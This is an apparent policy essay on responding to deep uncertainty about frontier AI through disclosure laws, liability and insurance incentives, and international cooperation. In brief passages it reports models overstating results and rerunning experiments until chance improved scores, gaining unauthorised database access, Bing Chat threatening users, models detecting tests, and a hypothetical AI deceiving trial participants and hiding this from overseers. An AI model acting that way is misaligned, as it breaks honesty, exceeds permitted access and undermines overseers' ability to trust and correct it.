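# Transparency, Incentives and International Cooperation as Responses to Uncertainty about Advanced AI

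## What is uncertain about advanced AI, and three proposed responses

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train them using large amounts of data and computing power, and people use them for many kinds of work, from writing software to analysing scientific results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples from March 2025. Newer models have long since overtaken both. Laws therefore seldom name models, and usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training.

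Nobody can say with confidence how fast advanced AI will improve or how dangerous it will become, and governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. Three responses are proposed repeatedly, often together: requiring developers to show what they know about the risks, giving them financial reasons to be careful, and getting rival states to cooperate. Whether this combination makes sense depends partly on what kind of uncertainty governments face.

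### Risk and deep uncertainty

A fire insurer does not know which houses will burn, but it has decades of records on how many do. This is risk in the narrow sense, where the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished it from uncertainty, where no such odds exist. Policy analysts now use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes or on the model for calculating them.

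The difference affects what a government can calculate. Suppose an AI accident would cost $1 trillion, and a rule costing $1 billion a year would reliably prevent it. If the yearly probability of the accident is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and the rule costs more than the loss it prevents. If the probability is one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the rule is well worth its cost. When informed people disagree about which probability is right, and no record of past accidents can settle the matter, a government can't use this calculation to decide whether to adopt the rule. Analysts then tend to look for policies that do tolerably well under many assumptions, or that produce information that would narrow the disagreement.

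AI fits this description well. Bommasani and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, but they add, "Experts disagree on the probability of these risks." They also report disagreement about how to define and measure artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that matches people at almost all mental work), whether anyone can build it, and when. More measurements alone will not bring people to agree if they differ on what to measure.

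At least four things are uncertain: how fast AI will progress, whether it will automate AI research, how much harm misuse or loss of control would cause, and whether safeguards work. Misuse means that a person uses a model for a harmful purpose. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it.

Incidents so far show that the hazard from advanced AI is real, but not how severe it could become. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks that if AI research automates itself within about a year, everyone will probably die.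 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents automated research, if done responsibly, as a possible way to make AI safer and build defences against dangerous systems, but adds that a rapid version may not be worth pursuing. AI research has never been automated in this way, so there is no track record for judging between these views.

Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its behaviour for problems. Their success on current models is weak evidence that they will work on stronger ones. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI might greatly speed up the development of its own successors as early as 2027, and that techniques for understanding and monitoring models might not keep up. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that Pachocki asked developers to agree on a common ceiling for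 development. The warning is the judgement of a well-placed insider, and no existing measurement could confirm or refute it.

### Different readings of the same months

The speed of progress is the best measured of the four, but the measurements are still consistent with different rates. The most widely cited series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new,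 harder tasks. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of a little over three at the slower rate and about ten at the faster one.

The slope of this curve is more certain than its height. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that ran to eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The slope could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that the check did not cover.

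A month before METR's update, the research group Epoch AI had tested whether a model could invent something. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to devise a new method for the later stages of training a model. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for the extra time its own method took, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye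 conclude that AI is far from automating AI research and that progress has been exceptionally fast.

These findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of task. METR's headline number comes from tasks with answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks almost without limit. Epoch AI's test required judgement about which ideas were worth trying. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar contrast in METR's own update, where METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. The dispute is over how far and how soon gains on checkable tasks will carry over to other work.

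Ramez Naam, a technology writer, expects the carry-over to be slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI in their daily work. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area.

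Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, interprets the period in the opposite way. A METR investigation inside Anthropic had concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more research labour this would require. A common simplification treats overall capability as the product of training computation and software improvements, so their growth rates add. For software alone to double the total rate, software progress must become 2.5 times as fast if computation had been growing half as fast as software, or three times as fast if they had been growing equally fast. Researchers also need computation for their experiments. If labour and experiments count equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so speeding it up two to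 three times requires four to nine times the labour. Because the easy discoveries are made first, Cotra raises the guess to about ten times the labour, compared with the roughly twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

The result depends heavily on its starting point. Mowshowitz reports that METR's range for the overall acceleration was about 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 the same steps, before the last adjustment, imply only two to three times the labour. Cotra had not seen the unpublished evidence either. But Naam had almost no data from Anthropic, so the two may be describing different companies, and an outsider cannot tell. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote that it thought Anthropic's strongest new model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was unsure.

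Forecasters who follow AI closely have also had trouble predicting progress over much shorter periods. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within two months, a new model's time horizon was measured at about 12 hours, with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the January forecast much too conservative.

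### The evidence dilemma

If legislatures wait for these arguments to be settled, they may act too late. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, popularized the term "evidence dilemma" for this predicament. Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain that a government that acts early risks entrenching policies that are ineffective because the technology has changed, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious harm. A half-measure does not resolve the dilemma, since it can come too early in one respect and too late in another, but governments can try to obtain the evidence sooner.

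Developers hold most of that evidence. They have unreleased models, records of how their own researchers use them, and much of the expertise needed to interpret both. They also decide what outsiders can see. METR, for example, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 using remote access and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR made its observations by 23 September, but the public could not read them until 9 November.

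The larger investigation at Anthropic went much deeper but was limited in a different way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and state that redactions had occurred. Anthropic explained that the material might help other developers move faster. That reason deserves some weight, since publishing ways to speed up progress could itself be dangerous. But the redactions leave the public with a conclusion about one of the most important questions in the field and without most of the evidence for it.

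### Three responses

Transparency means that outsiders can see and check what a developer does. One way to achieve it is disclosure, meaning what a developer publishes or reports to a government. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend protection for whistleblowers, assessment by third parties and a system for reporting harmful events after release. California followed much of this advice in a 2025 law, SB 53. Disclosure rules are appealing under deep uncertainty because a legislature can pass them without knowing how large the danger is, and the information disclosed may help it decide later. OpenAI goes further in principle than most such rules, holding that people also need to know how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories.

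Incentive alignment means arranging rewards and penalties so that the safer choice is also the profitable one. (This is different from "alignment" in the technical sense, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend.) A developer that releases a model early collects the revenue, while other people may bear much of any resulting harm. Liability law can make the developer pay for part of that harm, and an insurer that has to pay claims has reason to charge careless clients more. Governments can also fine, tax or subsidise developers, or buy only from those that meet a standard. The advantage is that the developer, who knows most about the model, decides how to reduce the risk. The difficulty is that AI has no equivalent of the records fire insurers use to judge risk.

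International cooperation ranges from shared testing methods and incident warnings to treaties that restrict what anyone may build. Frontier AI models come mainly from the United States and China, but they can cause harm in other countries. In some formal models of technology races, competitors cut safety effort for fear of falling behind. An agreement could relieve that pressure if each side could check the other's compliance, a process arms-control specialists call verification.

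Advocates of combining the three responses often add that they depend on one another. Information changes little if nobody has a reason to act on it, because a developer can publish an alarming test result and release the model anyway. Penalties work badly without information, because courts and insurers cannot assess conduct they cannot see. And one country's caution may achieve nothing if another country hurries ahead. Anthropic's redactions lend the idea some support, since competition limited what it disclosed. But Naam observes that OpenAI published detailed internal data and that Google appears to be following, which suggests that transparency can spread by example, without a treaty and with little financial penalty. The claim that the three responses depend on one another is therefore a hypothesis, and it could hold for some pairs but not others.

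There are five positions on these proposals. One group would start with disclosure, so that governments can collect evidence before committing to heavier rules. A second would start with financial incentives, through liability and insurance, and a third with an agreement between rival states. The other two groups reject the package as a whole. Advocates of light rules, adaptation and resilience think it goes too far and would rather strengthen society's ability to absorb harm. Advocates of binding limits consider it inadequate because a fully transparent and well-insured developer could still build something catastrophic.

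Much of the quarrel turns on five questions that evidence can at least partly answer:

1. Do disclosure laws show outsiders what they need to know?
2. Do developers keep their safety promises when they compete?
3. Can liability and insurance handle losses that are rare and very large?
4. Will rival governments cooperate, and can they check each other?
5. What do safety rules cost, and can they backfire?

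## The case for disclosure first

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from models that cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom wrote that California's approach had to be "based on empirical evidence and science", and the same month he asked three experts for the study that became the California Report. Supporters of starting with disclosure accept this demand for evidence, but developers hold most of the evidence, so they would first have developers disclose it.

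Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". The government relies on the expertise of developers, who know their own models best, but makes sure someone independent can check their claims. The report takes no position on any particular bill. Its recommendations would let developers build what they like, provided other people can find out what they are building and how they handle the risks.

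### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote Newsom's veto as one of several calls to hold off on regulation until the evidence improves. In reply, they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Doubt about whether an ingredient is harmful may be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the label, because the label helps people find out whether the ingredient is harmful.

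They list 15 process rules of this sort for AI. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, assess the risks, hire outsiders to do the same, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. A legislature could adopt any of these rules without first deciding which danger is serious.

Casper and colleagues give reasons to doubt that evidence will build up by itself while governments wait. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A government that waits for proof may therefore be waiting for documents that companies have good reason not to write. A clean record can also mislead,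 as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986.

Part of this criticism targeted a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which called for strong evidence of risk before any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues complained that five of the 17 had industry ties the article did not disclose. The two sides are closer on policy than this dispute suggests. The California Report, published four months after *Pitfalls*, recommends disclosure, outside testing and incident reports because they generate evidence. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one.

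### What a warning is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected loss from choosing now minus the expected loss from choosing after seeing the information. Suppose a strict safety rule causes a loss of 10 and removes a danger entirely. Having no rule causes a loss of 100 if the danger is real and no loss if it isn't, and the probability that it is real is 0.08. Without more information, the government should not adopt the rule, because the expected loss without it is 0.08 × 100 = 8, which is less than 10.

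If the government could find out for certain before choosing, it would adopt the rule only in the 8% of cases that need it. The expected loss would fall from 8 to 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, so perfect information is worth up to 7.2. An actual disclosure law would do less well. Suppose it catches half of the dangerous cases and never raises a false alarm. The government then loses 10 in the 4% of cases where it gets a warning and adopts the rule, and 100 in the 4% where the danger goes undetected. The expected loss is 0.4 + 4 = 4.4, so the disclosure is worth 3.6. If the law also produced false alarms in a tenth of the harmless cases, the value would drop to about 2.7.

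The result depends on how likely the danger was to begin with:

| Probability of danger | Better choice without information | Value of perfect information | Value of disclosure that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | No rule | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | No rule | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.08 | No rule | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.10 | Either | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.15 | Rule | 8.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.20 | Rule | 8.0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Rule | 5.0 | 0 |

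Information is worth most when the initial probability of danger is 0.10, where the government has the least reason to prefer either choice. Above about 0.18, the imperfect disclosure is worth nothing, because even after a reassuring report the chance of an undetected danger would exceed 10% and the government would still want the rule.

This is why the argument suits deep uncertainty. People who put the danger at 5% and people who put it at 15% disagree about the strict rule, but both should support disclosure. The argument doesn't apply to someone who puts the danger at 30%, who should want the strict rule immediately.

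The calculation also assumes that the government acts on a warning. If it would do nothing in response, the expected loss stays at 8 and the disclosure is worth zero. The same is true if the warning arrives after the harm has become irreversible. Legislators can reduce the risk of inaction by passing rules in advance that take effect automatically when a test produces a given result. People who disagree about whether that result will ever occur can still agree on what should follow if it does.

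### Tobacco, oil and seat belts

Bommasani and colleagues draw much of their case from older industries, including tobacco. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but stressed doubt in public. The first federal regulation, in 1966, put a single line on cigarette packets warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and had fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. Weak federal regulation also overrode stronger state efforts. The companies disclosed much of what they knew only after years of lawsuits, which led in 1998 to a settlement with estimated payments of $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

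The oil industry's history is similar. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative.

These cases show that companies can withhold evidence of serious harm for decades, but they give weaker support to the idea that disclosure would have been enough. Independent scientists had published strong evidence on smoking about a decade before the first warning label, but legislators were not yet willing to act on it. Bommasani and colleagues themselves conclude from the tobacco case that transparency is insufficient without independent verification, though they do not assume that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

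Their account of the early internet supports the same conclusion. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program, the Morris worm, compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned of such weaknesses years earlier, but policymakers kept reacting to individual incidents until the insecure design was too widespread to replace.

The report's success stories are building codes, pesticide regulation and seat belts, and all three require much more than publishing information. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, and by an official estimate they have since saved about 8,900 lives a year. Pesticide regulation comes closest to the disclosure-first model, because regulators examine toxicity studies and revisit their decisions as the science changes, but they can also restrict the product.

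### How disclosure might make AI safer

The most direct benefit of disclosure is better rules later. If developers publish their safety practices, a legislature can see whether they already do what a proposed rule would require. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they make public, gave 14 of them an average of 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for their models' effects once in use. The scores are old, and they measure openness, not safety. A legislator reading them could not have told whether a developer lacked safeguards or had merely not published them. A disclosure law is meant to provide that information.

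Disclosure can also hold companies to their safety commitments. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and certify that they are following it. Lying would be illegal. Developers would still write their own commitments and could make them modest, but they could no longer quietly ignore them or stop publishing once their models became more dangerous. Casper and colleagues would go further and let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that the least careful developer would be most at risk in a lawsuit. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025, including the United States, China and the European Union, had such a rule.

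Other companies also benefit from warnings, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on models from other developers. Aviation shares warnings through a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues suggest compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition of reportable events at first so that trivial reports do not bury serious ones. They acknowledge that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Reading the reports also costs money. The US cybersecurity agency's system for compulsory incident reports will cost an estimated several billion dollars over ten years.

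Even an honest developer can disclose only what it knows, so outside research needs protection. Independent researchers far outnumber any company's testers and have no commercial stake in the results. But many developers' terms of service prohibit the deliberate misuse that safety testing involves, and researchers who break them risk losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise of legal protection for good-faith testing like the one cybersecurity researchers already have.

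Finally, a disclosure law can extend whistleblower protections for a developer's own staff. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a violation of the law, and a developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Once it is illegal to lie about following the published policy, an employee who exposes the lie is reporting a violation, and the existing protections apply. Anthropic gives this as a reason for including the ban on false statements.

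Publishing information can expose security weaknesses or trade secrets, and news of one developer's progress may spur its rivals to hurry. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the industry's practices are still so immature that it could disclose much more before facing serious trade-offs. Developers can publish what their competitors already know, give commercially sensitive material to the government in confidence, and withhold details of a flaw until the affected companies have had time to fix it. The US Constitution may be a harder constraint, since compelling a company to publish something can violate its freedom of speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a requirement when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A list of completed tests should meet that standard, but a company's opinion of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe might not.

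### Why developers support it

Developers are among the strongest supporters of disclosure rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a US federal law, argues that elected governments should decide how fast AI advances, but currently have little means of seeing how far AI has begun to automate its own development. Under the proposal, developers would publish safety frameworks and reports, pay for a yearly third-party audit of whether they do what they say, and report critical safety incidents. CAISI, the US government body that tests frontier models, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable ones before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed a federal plan for outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs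 measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Anthropic's 2025 proposal gives a different reason. Agreeing on safety standards could take months or years, and methods of testing models go out of date within months, so detailed government standards would soon be wrong. Anthropic proposed disclosure as an interim step. It endorsed California's SB 53 partly because the bill lets developers choose their own safety measures. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that when the company tied itself to a fixed list of safety requirements, items of little importance could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turned out not to be on the list.

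By June 2026 Amodei had concluded that the interim step was over, because the risks were now clear enough, especially in cybersecurity, for the government to require testing and stop the release of models that fail. Anthropic (2026) published a framework to that effect, which states that transparency alone "is not sufficient". A disclosure-first policy is meant to allow heavier rules as the evidence comes in, so the change of mind counts partly in its favour. But the example Amodei stresses most is Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, which the company did not need a disclosure law to learn about.

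Legislators have been slower to act, though the proposals before them now go further. In early December 2026, three federal proposals would have set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Supporters of such powers still want disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in telling the Senate that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards. A month later, the group proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. A separate Senate measure, described in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce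 disclosure.

### Do disclosure rules serve the largest companies?

Companies that help write the rules they will face may benefit from them. A developer that already publishes safety reports loses little if the law requires them, while a competitor that publishes nothing has to catch up. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's proposal of the same name, compares the proposal's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it tries to enter the top tier. OpenAI states that small companies should not face unnecessary barriers, but it does not specify the threshold or who would pay.

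Exempting smaller developers answers much of this. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that the rules might start at around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Its 2026 framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP of total computation and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up below those thresholds would have no compliance costs, but it would face them if it grew large enough to be covered.

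The more serious worry is what companies may get in exchange for disclosure. OpenAI wants the federal law to preempt, or override, state laws on the same risks. Khan points out that Congress can override state laws immediately, whereas the federal tests and auditors meant to replace them will take years to build, so for a time there might be neither. The tobacco case is a worrying precedent, because there too a weak federal standard displaced stronger state ones. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal regime at least matches the strongest measures in its own framework. The two companies support similar disclosures but disagree about preemption, so a legislature can adopt the reporting duties without preempting state laws.

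### Can anyone compare the reports?

The second objection is technical. Khan observes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself, and OpenAI's proposal leaves "severe risk" undefined. The precedent for incident reporting is discouraging. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Very few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. Bommasani and colleagues also noted in 2025 that models can often detect that they are being tested, so some test results may mislead even when a company reports them honestly.

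Poor measurement makes disclosure less valuable because, in the earlier calculation, it leads to more missed dangers and more false alarms. Reports that nobody can compare also do little to make developers compete on safety. But poor measurement is a greater problem for strict rules than for disclosure. A rule that bans models above a certain level of danger is unworkable until someone can measure that level. A developer can still report which tests it ran, how it ran them and what it found, and researchers can use that information to devise better tests.

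Despite these criticisms, Khan considers transparency the part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could put into practice soonest, because developers' existing reports, SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice already provide templates. The plan's weakness is that each developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to redact, while the yearly audit would test only whether the company had followed the framework. Khan would have the law specify what each report must contain and how often it is due, appoint someone to settle disputes over redactions, and require developers to file a complete version with a regulator in confidence. These changes could be made before the science of measurement improves.

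## The case for changing developers' financial incentives

Disclosure by itself does not change who bears the losses when something goes wrong. If a model released early helps someone attack a power grid, the developer keeps the extra revenue from the early release, but most of the loss falls on people who never bought anything from it. Economists call this kind of loss a negative externality. Even a developer that knows the exact size of the loss has little reason to prevent the part that other people will bear.

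The textbook remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. Governments can do this for climate change by taxing each ton of carbon dioxide, since emissions are easy to measure even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a similar tax wouldn't work for AI because nobody can measure how much risk a given training run adds, but that victims can often trace an injury to a particular system and its maker. He would therefore rely on tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation.

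Competition reduces some dangers. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that customers dislike chatbots that invent facts, so a developer that fixes the problem gains sales. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt strangers, and a company racing for market share has little time to work on that protection. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This is some evidence that companies spend too little on safety, though the survey measured researchers' opinions, not companies' budgets.

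### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples.

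Weil wants strict liability for advanced AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A victim suing for negligence may be unable to name any established precaution that the developer neglected. Companies can also avoid negligence liability by adopting known safeguards, but having to pay for every accident would give them a reason to invent better safeguards.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence liability. A court can already find that releasing a dangerous model was careless, even if no safeguard would have made it safe. Developers also don't collect all the benefits of their models. A freely available model that finds software flaws may help many defenders as well as a few attackers, and a developer that had to pay for every attack might withhold it. Weil would subsidize such benefits and still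 make developers pay for the harm. To make negligence easier for victims to prove, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer it when a model malfunctions badly, for example by encouraging a user's suicide.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Both rules deter less when the damage exceeds what the defendant can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) observed that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they can lose no more than that. In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *L* is the loss. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. A strictly liable, risk-neutral company with assets *y* smaller than *L* will instead minimize *x + p(x)y*. Each extra dollar of care is worth less to the company than to society,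 so the company spends too little on care, or nothing if its assets are small enough.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1,000 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The expected loss falls by $5 billion, five times what the precaution costs. But a company with $50 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by just 0.5% of $50 billion, or $0.25 billion, and the company declines to spend the $1 billion. Under strict liability, it would take the precaution only if it had more than $200 billion to lose.

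A negligence rule lowers that threshold. If courts reliably cleared any company that took the precaution, taking it would remove the whole 1% risk of paying damages, so the company would take the precaution once its assets exceeded $100 billion.

| Company's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Takes the $1 billion precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | Under neither rule |
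| $150 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion | Only under negligence |
| $250 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion | Under both |

Shavell proved that negligence induces proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. This result depends on courts judging care accurately, which is hard with a technology this new.

In 2025 Trout considered which developers a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, while many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from nervous investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since estimated it would keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 share sales, which would easily cover such a judgment. But if that $117 billion were all Anthropic had to lose, strict liability would still not be enough to make it take the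 precaution in the example.

Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem. Shavell's model leaves out the future profits that a bankrupt company would lose and the ambitions of its founders. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if the law made OpenAI and xAI hold $20 billion in cash against accidents, because both believe they are in a race that will decide the future. If that is right, requiring developers to hold more assets would change little by itself, and a safety requirement that bound every competitor at once would do more.

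Financial distress could make matters worse. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused enormous harm and is awaiting judgment. It expects to go bankrupt unless it earns a lot of money quickly, so it may take even larger risks, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can put an insurer's money at stake, but companies that cannot pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy it voluntarily. In a small example from Shavell, 70 percent of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the buyer would not have had to bear if uninsured. This weak incentive to buy insurance is the reason for the proposal to make it compulsory.

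Suppose the percentages are yearly risks and the precaution is a yearly cost. If the company with $50 billion had to carry $200 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the expected claims, it would pay $2 billion a year without the precaution and $1 billion with it. The $1 billion saving would pay for the precaution, and the company would also be protecting its own assets. If the insurer could not tell whether the company had taken the precaution, the premium would be the same either way. Shavell shows that compulsory full cover then leads to no care at all, which is worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured company risks its own assets.

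*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) explains how insurers might observe how much care an AI developer takes. They would set premiums according to the computation used in training, the results of safety tests and how the developer releases its models. They would charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to be open. Insurers would reassess a developer for each new frontier training run and each decision to let anyone download a model. Developers would bear a share of each loss so that they remained careful.

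Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance depends on liability, since an insurer has nothing to price if its client rarely owes anyone compensation. But many potential victims already have their own insurance, and Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could make society pay for much of the same cover twice. The cover in the example is also about ten times the maximum Trout thinks any company can buy commercially.

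A government could instead require developers to hold a large minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that such a rule can shut out companies with few assets even when their activity would be worthwhile. A start-up might have enough money to pay for the average harm it causes but far too little for the worst case. If the minimum were $200 billion, only a handful of corporations could develop frontier AI.

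### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophes too large for any company or insurer to pay for, when a smaller accident shows that one was possible. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so the developer owes $10 million in ordinary compensation. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant also receives $20 million in punitive damages. The developer can afford this bill, so the prospect of paying it deters in a way that a $1 trillion judgment would not.

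The size of the deterrent depends on how often near misses happen. If only one such release in ten led to a lawsuit like this, the developer's expected penalty on the day of release would be $200 million, a tenth of the expected cost of the catastrophe. To make up the difference, the court would have to multiply the award by ten, to $20 billion, which might again be more than the developer could pay.

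The legal obstacles are considerable. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they resist awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but that legislatures are more likely to do so. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that such awards might violate defendants' constitutional right to due process and would give developers very little information about which risks to reduce. Trout prefers a government insurer that charges each developer a premium according to its risk.

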